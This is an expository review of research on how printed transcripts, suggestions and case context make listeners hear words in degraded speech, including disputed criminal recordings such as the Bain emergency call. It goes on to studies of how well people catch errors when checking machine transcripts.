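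Norris, McQueen and Cutler defended the second explanation in *Merging information in speech recognition* (2000). They argued that feedback never helps speech recognition, can hinder it, and is not required by any experimental result. Their model, Merge, combines sound and word knowledge only at the decision stage. The central argument, set out in *More why, less how*, is that if "kiss" already fits the sound best, sending that information back to the consonants and up again only strengthens its lead. Feedback could also make a listener hear sounds that are not there.

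The article drew many replies. In *Recognition of continuous speech requires top-down processing*, Stevens (2000) accepted that people might recognise isolated words from sound alone, but pointed out that in running speech the rules of the language change the sounds near word boundaries, and argued that listeners need higher-level knowledge to undo those changes. *Merging information versus speech recognition* (2000) objected that, by its creators' own account, the data Merge explains are not about speech recognition. People's decisions about consonants may reveal little about how they hear words. In *Feedback on feedback on feedback* (2000), Norris, McQueen and Cutler answered that the commentaries contained no new data or theoretical arguments that would make them revise their position.

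Davis and Johnsrude (2007) argued more broadly for feedback, including in how listeners group sounds into one voice and divide speech into words. In *Interaction in Spoken Word Recognition Models*, Magnuson, Mirman and colleagues (2018) ran TRACE, a computer model of word recognition, with feedback on and off to test whether feedback helps. With clean input and a vocabulary of 211 words, feedback sped up recognition of 57% of the words and slowed it for 27%. The advantage grew as the researchers added noise, and at the highest noise level the model recognised no words without feedback.

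Norris and colleagues replied that this shows only that feedback helps TRACE, which doesn't combine its evidence optimally to begin with. In a system that did, feedback would amplify the noise along with the signal and so would not help. This seems a fair answer to the claim that listeners must use feedback, but they may still use it, since nobody has shown that human hearing combines evidence optimally.

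A more direct test uses the way neighbouring sounds affect each other. A consonant halfway between "t" and "k" sounds more like "k" after "s" than after "sh". Researchers can blur the end of "Christmas" so that listeners can identify the "s" only by knowing the word, then see whether the next consonant still shifts towards "k". If it does, word knowledge has affected an early stage of hearing, since a bias in answering questions about the "s" would not explain the shift. *Do They Know It's Christmash?* (Luthra, Crinnion and colleagues, 2024) reports strong, replicated evidence of this kind. The question remains open, however. Norris and colleagues had cited earlier experiments that pointed the other way, and Luthra and colleagues were responding to five counter-arguments from McQueen, Jesse and Mitterer.

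The timing results are some of the best evidence that printed text changes hearing itself. The brain keeps a raw trace of a sound for only about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Text that appears 120 milliseconds after a word begins takes about another 100 milliseconds to read, so the listener finishes reading it barely in time to use that trace. Sohoglu and colleagues argue that if text only affected a later decision about what was said, such a short interval should not matter, because people can hold a word in mind for several seconds. They also consider whether listeners simply give less weight to late information, but think this unlikely when listeners are not rushed.

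Brain recordings provide similar evidence. When matching text made vocoded speech clearer, Wild and colleagues found changes in the first area of the cortex to process sound. In earlier work, Sohoglu and colleagues found that activity changed in frontal regions before it changed in auditory ones, as expected if knowing the word influences how the brain processes the sound. *Evidence for causal top-down frontal contributions to predictive processes in speech perception* compares healthy people with patients who have a form of dementia that impairs speech and affects the frontal lobes. Matching text increased the clarity of vocoded words more for the patients than for the healthy people.

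The brain evidence fits some versions of feedback better than others, however. Better sound and matching text both made the speech seem clearer, but better sound increased the response in auditory cortex, while matching text reduced it. TRACE would predict that both affect the response in similar ways. Sohoglu and colleagues therefore prefer a theory in which the brain predicts the incoming sound and responds mainly to what it failed to predict. Norris and colleagues consider the brain findings inconclusive, because they could come from feedback that serves another purpose, such as learning. They accept that feedback helps listeners learn, so faster learning of vocoded speech does not count against their view.

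Text probably affects the early processing of badly degraded speech, but a late decision could still explain much of what listeners report. That decision may not be deliberate. Even if Norris and colleagues are right, a person who reports "beat" may never have been aware of choosing between two words.

### Why it feels like hearing

Listeners often do not realize that text has influenced what they hear, whereas people who guess a word usually know they are guessing. One reason may be that listeners attribute the ease of understanding to the sound itself.

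In a 1988 experiment by Jacoby, Allan, Collins and Larwill, people judged white noise played with a spoken sentence to be quieter when they had come across the sentence before. Familiar sentences are easier to make out, and listeners seem to have attributed this to quieter noise rather than to memory. *Shattered illusions* (1999) reports that the effect lasted up to a week. After a day, amnesic patients showed an effect that was only marginally above chance but not significantly smaller than the comparison group's, which suggests that a listener may not need to remember the earlier encounter. Familiarity can also affect how loud speech seems. In PsyPost's *Your perception of loudness bends to what you know*, a researcher named New says that known words sound slightly louder than nonsense words at the same volume.

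Higham and colleagues found a similar mistake with their muffled words. They asked students to estimate how many people out of 100 could identify each one. On some trials the students had just heard the word clearly and were told to ignore this. Their estimates still averaged 48, compared with 40 when they had not heard the word clearly first. The bias also appeared in a second experiment, in which the word was shown on a screen instead of spoken clearly. Someone who has read a transcript may therefore think the recording is clear enough for anybody to hear the same words.

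This explanation makes the clarity ratings harder to interpret. If a word is easier to process because the listener has just read it, the listener may rate it as clearer even though it sounds no different. The timing results do not rule this out, because text that arrives too late cannot make the word easier to process as the listener hears it. The brain recordings do not rely on self-report, but they do not show what the listener experienced.

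In *Blurring past and present*, Failes, Sommers and Jacoby (2020) asked 118 participants whether they had heard a word or guessed it. They played sentences such as "She put the toys in the fox", with noise over the last word only. They warned participants that the sentence would sometimes be misleading, and it pointed to the correct word in only a third of the trials. Even so, they estimate from a statistical model that a typical younger adult reported the expected word ("box" in this example) for about one in three of the misleading sentences, and a typical older adult for about two in five.

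After each answer, participants said whether they had heard the specific sounds of the word, had known the word without hearing them, or had guessed. Younger adults who had wrongly reported the expected word were roughly twenty times as likely to say they had heard it as to say they had guessed. Older adults were no more likely than younger adults to say they had guessed. The misleading information came from the sentence rather than from a transcript, but a warning did not stop it from misleading people, and most people who made the mistake were unaware of it.

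Failes and colleagues call this false hearing. Participants who were more prone to it also tended to make more errors in a separate false-memory test (a correlation of 0.39), so the same ability may help people resist misleading cues in both tasks. Older adults were more susceptible than younger adults, even though they had identified more words when the sentence gave no clue. But older adults also respond to the sound itself. In *Lexical Effects on the Perceived Clarity of Noise-Vocoded Speech*, an online experiment that showed matching or non-matching text before vocoded speech, both age groups rated the speech as clearer when the sound was sharper.

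Listeners who experience false hearing are not always very confident in what they think they heard. In *Using Eye-Tracking to Investigate an Activation-Based Account of False Hearing*, younger adults rated their confidence in these errors at an average of 3.12 out of 5, close to neutral, and older adults at 3.93. Yet the two groups were about equally confident when they were right.

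## What have disputed criminal recordings shown about misleading transcripts?

Unlike speech degraded in a laboratory, a poor recording from a criminal case usually has no clear version that shows what the speaker said, and a listener who hears the wrong words may help to convict somebody. Researchers have played several such recordings to volunteers, with and without telling them the words an investigator believed were there. One of the recordings is an emergency call from New Zealand.

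### The Bain call

In 1994 David Bain, a young man in Dunedin, called for an ambulance and said his family were all dead. A year later a jury convicted him of murdering his parents, his brother and his two sisters. The call was in evidence at the trial, but only in a general way. Most of it is easy to follow, and nobody noticed anything special about four seconds of heavy breathing in the middle.

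The Privy Council in London quashed the convictions in 2007, which led to a retrial. While police were preparing the thirteen-year-old recording of the 111 call for the retrial, a detective at a sound studio thought he heard "I shot the prick" in the breathing. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Sounds on 111 call irrelevant*, the ambulance officer who took the call had never noticed these words. After learning of them and listening again, the officer heard "I shot the prick I shot" and was "stunned" to have missed it.

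The prosecution wanted the jury to hear this as an admission, but experts on both sides advised against it. Fraser and Kinoshita say the experts all thought the phrase inaccurate. The record of the appeal hearing, the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *David Cullen Bain v The Queen* (2009), is less definite. The prosecution's own experts, French and Harrison, could not rule the phrase out. They thought the sounds could equally be a breath that happened to resemble words, and said it would be unsafe to put the phrase to a jury. Foulkes, for the defence, agreed that nobody could settle whether the sounds were speech. RNZ's *Bain's 111 recording released* (2009) reports that Philip Rose, who analysed the call for the defence, heard "can't" where the detective had heard "shot". It is therefore safer to call the phrase unsupported than false, although the researchers who later used the recording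 treat it as false.

French had known the phrase from the start. A colleague who transcribed the call without knowing it wrote something quite different. *Breathless reporting?*, by the media lawyer Price (2009), gives this as a tentative "I can't touch it". After learning the phrase, the colleague could understand how somebody might hear it. French also cut up breaths from other parts of the call and joined them into sounds that had no linguistic content but that a listener could easily take for whispering.

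The Court of Appeal, one of three courts that considered the recording, doubted that random movements of the tongue and lips would produce a sentence that made sense in context. This overlooks that many different sentences would have sounded incriminating to a detective, and a breath is much more likely to resemble one of them than this one in particular. The context also gave the phrase little support. In the draft transcript printed by the NZ Herald, the breathing comes after the ambulance officer checks a street name and before he asks for a telephone number. Bain then whispered four digits of the number on an outgoing breath. The experts accepted those sounds as speech partly because they were clearer and partly because Bain repeated the digits a moment later, whereas nothing in the conversation confirmed the disputed sounds in this way.

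The High Court judge and three Court of Appeal judges listened to the recording, already knowing the phrase, and ruled that the jury could hear it without a transcript. The NZ Herald quotes the Court of Appeal as saying that the sounds "can undoubtedly be heard as an inculpatory sentence". The same judges remarked that apparently nobody except the detective, and perhaps the studio staff, had heard the sentence unprompted. The five Supreme Court judges did not listen to the recording. Bain's lawyer had urged them not to, because they now knew what they would hear and where.

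Price points out that every judge who listened to the recording ruled it admissible. Priming may have contributed to those rulings, but the judges may have differed more about the law than about what they heard. The Supreme Court accepted that people could hear the phrase, but excluded it because the experts could not tell whether the sounds were words.

Three of the five Supreme Court judges held that the sounds were irrelevant. All five agreed that, even if relevant, the sounds were more likely to mislead the jury than to help it. Two added that the suggestion that Bain had said the words could bias a juror's view of the other evidence, even if the juror decided he had not said them. *Sounds and unsoundness* (2009), a legal commentary, agrees with the result but argues that the court should have stopped at relevance, because nobody can weigh a piece of evidence before establishing what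 it is.

On 6 March 2009, in *Bain v R*, the Supreme Court of New Zealand ordered the passage cut from the recording. The jury acquitted Bain on 5 June. Because the jurors never heard the passage, their verdict is no evidence of how the phrase would have affected them.

### Can contrary evidence undo the effect?

The recording became public after the retrial, which allowed researchers to test the phrase on volunteers. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) played the call to 190 people over the internet and revealed the evidence in stages. Participants gave their first impressions of the caller before they knew of any murder allegation. The researchers later split them randomly into two groups, suggested the incriminating phrase to one and gave the other similar evidence without it. Finally, all participants learned that experts had rejected the phrase and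 that a jury had acquitted Bain, and then gave their own verdicts.

Hardly anyone heard the phrase before the researchers suggested it. Afterwards, about 30% of the group given the suggestion heard it. Fraser (2011), summarizing the results, reports that about half of those who heard it still did after learning what the experts thought.

That was roughly 15% of the group. In the other group, which learned of the phrase only at the end and was told that experts had dismissed it, 14% also heard it. So the early suggestion may not have been why people still heard the phrase. Knowing the phrase seems to have been enough for about one listener in seven, even when it came with its rebuttal. The experiment lasted a single session, so it cannot show whether the effect would persist over the weeks of a trial.

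People who heard the phrase were much more likely to find the caller guilty, but hearing it did not necessarily cause their verdicts. Participants who distrusted the caller at the start also tended to find him guilty at the end. Someone who dislikes how a caller sounds may be more inclined both to hear a confession and to convict. Fraser and colleagues suggest that judgments of guilt may have rested on first impressions of how the caller spoke.

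When an expert rejects an interpretation, that does not give listeners another one. Fraser and Kinoshita tested whether a more plausible alternative would protect listeners better. They played 15 seconds of the call to 50 students at the Australian National University, most of them from an introductory forensic linguistics course. The students could replay the audio as often as they liked, and had a transcript of the lines before and after the breathing, with a gap for the breathing itself.

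After listening without any suggestion of what was said, 25 students received the suggestion "I shot the prick" and then "I can't breathe". The other 25 received the same suggestions in the opposite order. Each suggestion was worded mildly, as something "some people think they hear".

| Order of suggestions | Listening cold | After the first suggestion | After the second suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
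| "I shot the prick", then "I can't breathe" | Nobody heard "I shot the prick"; 36% heard "I can't breathe" | About half accepted "I shot the prick"; 16% still gave "I can't breathe" | 68% accepted "I can't breathe" |
| "I can't breathe", then "I shot the prick" | Nobody heard "I shot the prick" | 84% accepted "I can't breathe" | About half accepted "I shot the prick" |

Nearly all the students who accepted "I shot the prick" as the first suggestion were confident, and all but one of them changed their minds a few moments later. In the other group, a large majority accepted "I can't breathe", and about half the group then accepted "I shot the prick". Whether or not Bain said anything, these students cannot have been right both times.

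The suggestions also made students less likely to report hearing no words. Across both groups, 19 of the 50 students (38%) heard no words before any suggestion, compared with seven (14%) after the first suggestion and six (12%) after the second. If the sounds were only breath, most of the students who were right at first abandoned the correct answer.

These changes probably look larger than they were, because students were asked whether the speaker "might have said" the phrase, and only those who answered no then wrote down what they heard instead. A student who still heard "I can't breathe", or only breathing, but conceded that the detective's phrase was possible would have counted as accepting it. The drop from 36% to 16% was also a drop from just nine students to four.

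Fraser and Kinoshita suggest that hearing the false phrase first made listeners less ready to accept the better one, since 84% accepted "I can't breathe" when it was suggested first and only 68% when it was suggested second. With 25 people in each group, the difference is four people, which could easily be chance. The much larger swings within each group are harder to attribute to chance, and they are a good reason to doubt that a jury given two rival transcripts will pick the right one.

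### Knowing the story of the case

Unlike the students, who knew nothing about the murders, jurors know the story before they hear the recording. *The power and persistence of contextual priming* (Fraser and Stevenson, 2014) tested how much knowing the story matters, using a secret recording from an Australian murder trial.

The jury at that trial had to decide what the defendant had agreed with a man already convicted of the killing. The defendant would be guilty of murder if the agreement was to commit it, but of a lesser crime if it was only to hide it. A detective heard "at the start we made a pact" in a very indistinct whisper on the recording. The jury convicted the defendant of murder, and the sentence was thirty years. When the chances of appeal had run out, the defence consulted Fraser, who found that neither the individual sounds nor the rhythm and melody of the whisper supported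 the phrase. An application to review the conviction failed.

In the first of two experiments, participants heard an excerpt without any background. None of them heard anything like the detective's phrase before it was suggested, and the suggestion had a weak but statistically significant effect. In the second experiment, participants first read or heard a story resembling the real case, and a majority then accepted the phrase. Many of them used it in deciding whether the speaker was guilty.

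Contextual and textual priming worked together here. The weak effect and the majority came from two separate experiments, so differences between the participants may have contributed to the gap, but the gap is large. Some people may also have accepted the phrase because it suited the story, without hearing it any more clearly.

It is reasonable to use background knowledge to interpret a poor recording, but a mistake to count that knowledge twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other evidence makes a juror think a murder pact is as likely as not, or odds of 1 to 1. The whisper fits "we made a pact" no better than it fits anything else, so it should leave the odds unchanged. But the juror hears the phrase because the story primed them to, then treats it as new evidence that quadruples the odds. The juror now puts the odds of a pact at 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, although the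 recording has added no evidence.

The detective may have gone through the same process. Fraser notes that the case had connections with Adelaide, money and banks, and that a later stretch of the recording vaguely resembles "Adelaide bank account". But the detective had just heard a reference to a pact, and instead transcribed part of the later stretch as another reference to a pact.

The effect of background knowledge was less clear with the Bain call. Fraser and Kinoshita think the phrase may have stuck better in the 2011 experiment, where people knew about the murders, than with their own students, who did not. Yet only about 30% of people in the 2011 experiment heard the phrase after it was suggested, compared with about half of the students. The two experiments asked different questions, so comparing them is a poor test of the effect of background knowledge.

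### How well must the words fit the sound?

For *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, Fraser (2017) made up the phrase "Adelaide bank account" to see how easily people would accept it. The experiment used one minute of the same secret recording. The 76 participants, all native English speakers with normal or better hearing, first wrote down whatever they could make out.

The participants agreed on almost nothing. In one 15-second stretch, 93% wrote the word "money", but the words around it varied from "money barbeque garden shed" to "now we're going to get the money". Fraser then divided the participants at random into two groups and asked each to find one phrase in the recording, either "Adelaide bank account" or the detective's "at the start we made a pact".

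All 37 people who were looking for the bank account phrase found it, and 25 of them said they had definitely heard it. Of the 39 looking for the pact phrase, 11 located it in the same stretch as the detective. Participants could then transcribe the recording again, and about four in five did. The table shows the share who wrote down each phrase in full, in the stretch where it was supposed to be.

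| Phrase | Everyone, listening cold | People given this phrase | People given the other phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adelaide bank account" | 1% | 80% | 13% |
| "At the start we made a pact" | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The last column makes this the most convincing of the experiments on suggested phrases. People given the other phrase listened just as many times and answered the same kind of question, so extra listening alone cannot explain the difference between 80% and 13%. Participants also had to write the words themselves, which is a stricter test than agreeing that a speaker might have said them. This made them somewhat more cautious, since fewer people wrote each phrase down than had claimed to find it.

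The invented phrase did better because it fitted the sound better, which is why Fraser chose it. A quarter of the participants had written "bank account", though not "Adelaide", before anyone suggested the phrase. Nobody knows what the speaker said there, but the phrase was still a poor fit for the whole utterance, because it left out syllables before, between and after the ones it matched.

The suggestion also changed how people heard a different part of the recording, where the detective had heard the pact. Only 3% of participants wrote "bank" for that part when they listened without a suggestion, compared with 37% of those given "Adelaide bank account". Some commented that they could hear more now that they knew the recording was about a bank account. They had taken a topic from the wrong phrase and used it to interpret the rest.

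Fraser warns against concluding that people can be made to hear anything. Most participants never heard the pact, even when listening for it. How well a phrase fits a sound also depends on more than matching consonants and vowels. In *Research Report*, Clements made up four phrases for another unintelligible recording, which persuaded fewer people than phrases already in circulation. Clements suspects that the invented phrases matched the individual sounds well enough but not the overall rhythm and melody.

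### Cleaner audio and repeated listening

Enhancement, which means processing audio to reduce noise, can make a bad recording more pleasant to listen to, but no general technique reliably makes unintelligible speech intelligible. Enhancement can also make a wrong transcript more believable.

A 2016 American documentary about an unsolved murder played noises from the end of an emergency call and presented four phrases that enhancement had supposedly revealed. The noises were probably somebody typing. In an experiment that Fraser published in 2020, described in The Conversation, half of 78 participants heard the film's original audio and half heard the enhanced version. Before they had a transcript, nobody in either group heard anything like the phrases, and most did not even hear a human voice. With one, nearly half heard at least one phrase. The enhanced version made people more willing to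 accept more of the phrases with more confidence (63%, against 24% for the original).

The enhancement had not helped anyone make out the words, so its effect depended on the transcript. One possible reason is that listeners trust a less noisy recording more. Another is that the processing made the noises slightly more like speech. The experiments on degraded words found that text affects what people hear only when the sound has some feature of speech.

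Clements separated the effect of the enhanced sound from the effect of believing that somebody had improved it. All 182 participants heard only the film's enhanced audio throughout. Before Clements suggested any phrases, only ten people had any opinion about what the words might be, and no two wrote the same thing. Clements then suggested the film's four phrases to one group and the four invented phrases to another. Of those given the film's phrases, 70% reported hearing "Help me Jesus", 67% "We're not speaking to you" and 58% "What did you find?"

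Clements then played the same audio again, after telling half of each group that they would hear an enhanced version and asking the other half just to listen again. Acceptance of the false phrases rose in both halves, but more in the second. So telling people the audio was enhanced added nothing to the effect of replaying it, and some of the apparent benefit of enhancement may be due to repetition.

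These people already had the suggested phrases when they listened again, so they did not have an open mind. Repeated listening without a suggestion may do no harm, and it might help. Participants may also have felt that a second request called for a more positive answer. Even so, the result undermines a natural defence of a doubtful transcript, that its writer has listened many times. After a wrong first guess, replaying the recording may only make the listener surer of it.

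At the last stage, Clements asked whether each phrase came from a man, a woman or a child. The question was deliberately leading, since there were no speakers. People given the film's phrases were more likely to assign voices to them than people given the invented ones. Participants with training in linguistics were no less susceptible than the rest, and on average they were more confident when they accepted a false phrase.

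### From police transcripts to machine transcripts

In all these experiments, the suggested words came from a detective, a film-maker, an expert or the experimenter, and none tested the output of ASR software. But the way text affects hearing does not seem to depend on who wrote it. A listener who reads "at the start we made a pact" expects the same sounds next whether the line came from a detective or a program. A wrong line in an ASR transcript can therefore probably make people hear words in very poor audio that they would not have heard otherwise.

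How often this would happen with machine transcripts is much less certain, because software makes different mistakes from people. An ASR system given only the audio is not influenced by a theory of the case, so it would not transcribe a pact for that reason. But on a very poor recording it may produce a fluent sentence with little resemblance to the sound, as Sonix did when it transcribed a question about hand signals as one about the High Court. Like the pact, such a sentence might persuade few people who knew nothing about the case, but it might persuade many more jurors who knew the story.

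On a somewhat better recording, ASR errors often sound like the words they replace. In that respect they are more like "Adelaide bank account", which 80% of people wrote down, than like the pact. But a better recording also gives listeners more evidence against the error, and these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. They used short stretches of a few recordings, chosen because people could barely understand them. The word that came closest to being clear was "money", which 93% of people wrote down before the suggestions. Afterwards, 83% of those given the bank account and 90% of those given the pact still wrote it. This is consistent with text having little effect on how people hear clear speech, but neither phrase gave listeners a reason to replace "money" with something else.

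A machine transcript is also a whole document, whereas most participants received a phrase or two. This could make an error more persuasive. If the first ten lines match the recording, a listener has some reason to trust the eleventh, and a wrong line can suggest a topic for the lines around it, as the bank account did. But a full transcript also gives a listener more chances to notice an obvious mistake and become suspicious of the rest. "Some people think they hear" is a weaker recommendation than an official transcript, but perhaps a stronger one than a label warning that software produced the text.

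The participants were not typical either. Many were students or had volunteered because speech interested them, and most knew that they were taking part in a test of perception. Fraser and Kinoshita argue that this should have made them more critical than jurors, who also rarely hear a recording before being told what it says. That is plausible, but jurors also hear cross-examination, discuss the evidence with one another and have a strong reason to be careful. The percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to what happens in a courtroom, and a worse one to what happens when someone in an office checks the minutes of a meeting.

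If three colleagues read a doubtful line in an ASR transcript of a poor recording, then play the audio and all hear it, their agreement does not count as three separate confirmations, because they all started from the same suggestion. It would be much better evidence if three people wrote down the same words without seeing the transcript. Even that would not settle the matter, since about a third of the students heard "I can't breathe" in the Bain call without any prompting, and the sound may have been only a breath.

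## Do people notice errors when they check a machine transcript against the audio?

People who check a machine transcript correct many of its errors but leave others, including some that change the meaning. Researchers at the University of York asked participants to find and correct the errors in an ASR transcript. Where the speaker said "But yeah, no", the transcript had "Yeah I know". Harrington told the House of Lords inquiry *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts* in 2025 that only 40% of participants corrected this error.

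This error is hard to hear because "no" and "know" sound identical. The two versions differ in sound only by the missing "but" and the added "I". Harrington treats the "no" as a denial, though people also say "yeah, no" without denying much. Either way, the transcript has the speaker claiming knowledge they never claimed, which could matter in a police interview.

Harrington's evidence does not give the number of participants or an overall correction rate, and the example may be one of the more striking ones. Harrington and James Tompkinson presented a pilot study, probably the same experiment, at a conference in July 2026. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the pilot's participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns, even though the audio was favourable.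 Neither account mentions a group that transcribed the same audio without a draft, so some participants might have written "Yeah I know" anyway.

To measure the software's errors in their 13 recordings, Harrington and colleagues needed correct transcripts, which they made by correcting the software's output. All three checked every transcript, and Harrington then reviewed them several more times. Despite their extensive phonetic training, they too missed several errors in the early rounds. Any error they never caught would have been counted as correct, so the software's true error rate may be slightly higher than the one they report.

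*Is Semi-Automatic Transcription Useful in Corpus Creation?* (Simonotti, Pannitto and colleagues, 2026) compares Italian transcripts that people typed from scratch with Whisper drafts that people corrected. Whisper sometimes produced a real word that sounded like the right one, such as "ovunque" (everywhere) for "comunque" (anyway). In these places, the corrected drafts seemed to match Whisper's version more often than the manual transcripts did, which suggests that the correctors had accepted some of the mistakes. They consistently fixed non-words such as "diabetto" for "diabete" (diabetes), and absurdities such as "supernano" (super dwarf) for "adesso prendiamo" (now we take). The researchers examined only about 600 words by hand and give no counts, so this evidence is tentative.

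### Correcting a draft or starting from scratch

The 11 transcribers in the Italian experiment were interns working on KIParla, a collection of spoken Italian. Four counted as experts because they had already transcribed at least 45 minutes of speech. Each intern spent one two-hour session transcribing from scratch and another correcting a Whisper draft of a different conversation. Simonotti and colleagues scored the results against transcripts they had prepared themselves or that an expert had revised.

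| | From scratch | Correcting a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average word error rate | 25.6% | 22.1% |
| Best and worst transcriber | 15.9% and 39.4% | 15.1% and 29.8% |
| Audio completed by all 11 | 54 minutes | 45 minutes |

Seven of the 11 people were more accurate with a draft and four were less. Three novices improved by about seven to ten percentage points, while another got worse by nine. The draft may not explain all of the average improvement, because everyone worked from scratch first and so had more practice by the second session, and some conversations were harder than others.

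Simonotti and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that drafts made the work faster. This is hard to reconcile with their own progress figures, in which seven of the 11 interns completed less audio with a draft. The interns spent the first part of the draft session preparing Whisper's output, which may explain some of the shortfall, but anyone using the method would have to do similar work. Nine of the 11 still found using a draft at least slightly more practical than typing everything themselves.

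Earlier results on speed and accuracy are just as mixed. *A Recorded Debating Dataset* (2017) reports that starting from an ASR draft can halve transcription time at similar quality, but its transcribers had all passed a test requiring 98% accuracy. In *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021), correction reduced the share of wrong characters in Portuguese drafts from 27% to 17%, but the draft saved no time in a separate test that simulated a native speaker who understood everything at once. *Manual Post-editing of Automatically Transcribed Speeches from the Icelandic Parliament* (2018) cites research in which editors varied widely and needed more advanced strategies to improve a good draft as much as a poor one. As software improves and leaves fewer errors, each one may therefore be harder to find.

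Correcting captions during a live event is harder still, because the speech keeps going. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann asked 60 people, in groups of three, to correct the captions of a ten-minute German science video as it played, without pausing or rewinding. The speaker was a professional with clear pronunciation, and the captions started with a word error rate of 9.3%. Correction reduced this to 6.2% on average, leaving about two-thirds of the errors. The best group reached 5.2%. The researchers tried four ways of dividing the work, including playing the audio to each person at a different delay, and found no significant difference between them.

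The people correcting the captions also learned less from the video. They answered an average of four questions about it correctly, compared with 5.5 for 15 people who only watched. Twenty-two of the people correcting captions commented that they had concentrated on finding errors rather than on the content. This focus could make them worse at checking, because a person who isn't following the content is less likely to notice that a sentence contradicts the one before.

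Counting errors may understate how useful checkers are. Kuhn and colleagues cite studies in which people removed 30 to 50% of the errors and tended to choose the ones that most affected comprehension. But people can only fix the errors they notice, and they may miss one like "Yeah I know" because it makes sense.

### Why errors get past a checker

A participant who left "Yeah I know" in the York transcript may have heard those words because they were on the page. Another may have been thinking about the previous line, and a third may have heard "But yeah, no" and assumed that the software was right. In each case, the error was easier to leave in because it was plausible. The wrong words are close enough to the sound for priming to work, they don't stand out to an inattentive reader, and they give a trusting reader no reason for doubt.

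People can miss errors even when they know the right words and have no reason to trust the software. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) asked 48 people to read sentences aloud. Google's software transcribed each sentence, and a synthetic voice read the result back once. In one case, "I do recommend your book" came back as "I really do command your book group". Participants could still see the original sentence when they marked the errors, but they located only 49% of them. They found 62% of missing words, 49% of wrong words and 2% of added words. Yet in every version of the task, at least 86% of participants agreed that errors were easy to identify.

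Inattention and the difficulty of remembering a sentence after one hearing are likely causes of these failures. A misleading transcript cannot explain them, since the participants never saw one. People may also have heard the sentence they had meant to say, an effect of expectation in the opposite direction from the York experiment. Someone checking a transcript of their own remarks could make the same mistake.

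To find out why people leave a particular error in a draft, researchers first need a second group to transcribe the same audio from scratch. Suppose 90% of that group correctly wrote "But yeah, no", compared with 40% of the people given the draft. The draft would then have caused most of the failures among the people who used it. If only 45% got it right from scratch, the main problem would be the recording.

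The researchers could then question the people who had missed the error. They would first point to the line, without saying that it was wrong, and ask them to listen again. Anyone who now corrected it had probably not been paying attention the first time. The researchers would then tell the others that the line was wrong, to separate those who had deferred to the software from those who still heard the transcript's wording in the audio. This warning should come second because it also makes people listen harder. A few people would still be misclassified, since a second playing can help even someone who was attentive during the first.

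Researchers can also test for deference by changing the label on a transcript. In the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics' *Book of Abstracts* (2025), Pepper, Foulkes and Harrington outline an experiment with a two-minute simulated police interview. Each participant would receive a transcript produced by ASR or typed by an untrained person, labelled, truly or falsely, as the work of software or a human. Participants would rate how much they trusted the transcript and mark any errors. If they marked fewer errors under the human label, they might have heard the errors and let them pass, or the label might have made them listen less carefully. A record of which passages they replayed would help to distinguish these explanations.

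To test whether an error's plausibility affects how often people notice it, an experiment would have to compare wrong words that sound equally like the right one but differ in whether they make sense. The recording would have to stay the same. The experiment should also include people who see only the text, because a reader can correct an absurd error like "super dwarf" without playing the audio, so fixing many such errors doesn't show that a checker listened to the lines that made sense.

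### How forensic experts protect themselves

Experts who transcribe indistinct audio for courts usually avoid starting from somebody else's draft. According to Harrington, they begin with no information about the case and write down what they can hear. They typically produce several drafts before receiving any details, and then get only those that seem relevant, in stages. Two or more people work on almost every transcript where this is possible. In some laboratories one person checks another's draft, while in others each person transcribes the audio independently and they compare the results. Working independently should protect better against priming, because a colleague who reads the first draft before listening can be primed by it, just as someone checking a machine transcript can.

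Experts also mark speech they cannot make out as unintelligible and explain the limits of the recording in a report, but ASR software often does neither. Harrington and colleagues found 69 passages in their recordings that they could not reliably interpret. The software produced words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps.

Untrained people leave more gaps. In Harrington's *Transcription in noise*, 135 members of the public transcribed short clips from mock police interviews without a draft to work from. They got 84.4% of the words right at the lowest noise level, 69.2% with more noise and 49.4% with the most. Omitted words made up 57% of their errors at the lowest noise level and 73% at the highest. They sometimes invented things too. For a sentence that ended "any of the people that work there", one person wrote "It's hard when you spend all day working." But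 readers who see a page full of gaps can tell that the recording is bad, which they can't tell from a fluent draft.

The expert method is slow. Richard Rhodes of the Forensic Voice Centre, a private laboratory in York, estimates that indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 times its length to transcribe. At that rate, a ten-minute covert recording would take 10 to 17 hours, not counting preparation and the report. Ordinary transcription often takes four to ten times the length of the audio.

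There is little direct evidence that this effort produces more accurate transcripts. Harrington cites a survey in which experts largely agreed on their methods, but agreement does not show that the methods work. UK experts in this field do not have to prove that their methods work before giving evidence. Harrington (2024), in *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system*, called for research to validate the methods and for tests of transcribers' proficiency. The Forensic Voice Centre has since developed such tests, using recordings whose true wording is known, and has compared its experts with ordinary listeners. Its IAFPA conference abstract describes the comparison but gives no scores.

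The indirect evidence is better for some precautions than for others. Cold listening clearly keeps out a suggested phrase, since hardly anybody in the experiments on disputed recordings heard the detective's words before somebody supplied them, but it doesn't ensure that the listener hears the right words. Independent drafts can at least expose a disagreement. In one of Rhodes's cases, the police thought the speakers on a recording were discussing weights of drugs, but an independent transcript showed that they were talking about how much they could lift in the gym. Phonetic training without these precautions seems to protect much less, judging by the errors Harrington and colleagues missed in their own drafts.

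### When a checked draft may still be the better choice

Experts who spend days on a few minutes of audio produce only a minority of transcripts. In England and Wales, untrained people usually transcribe police interviews, and *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (2023) reports that their records summarise large sections and paraphrase others. A clerk who condenses half an hour of questions into a paragraph may lose far more than a checker who misses a pronoun. A corrected machine transcript would preserve most of the wording and could be ready sooner.

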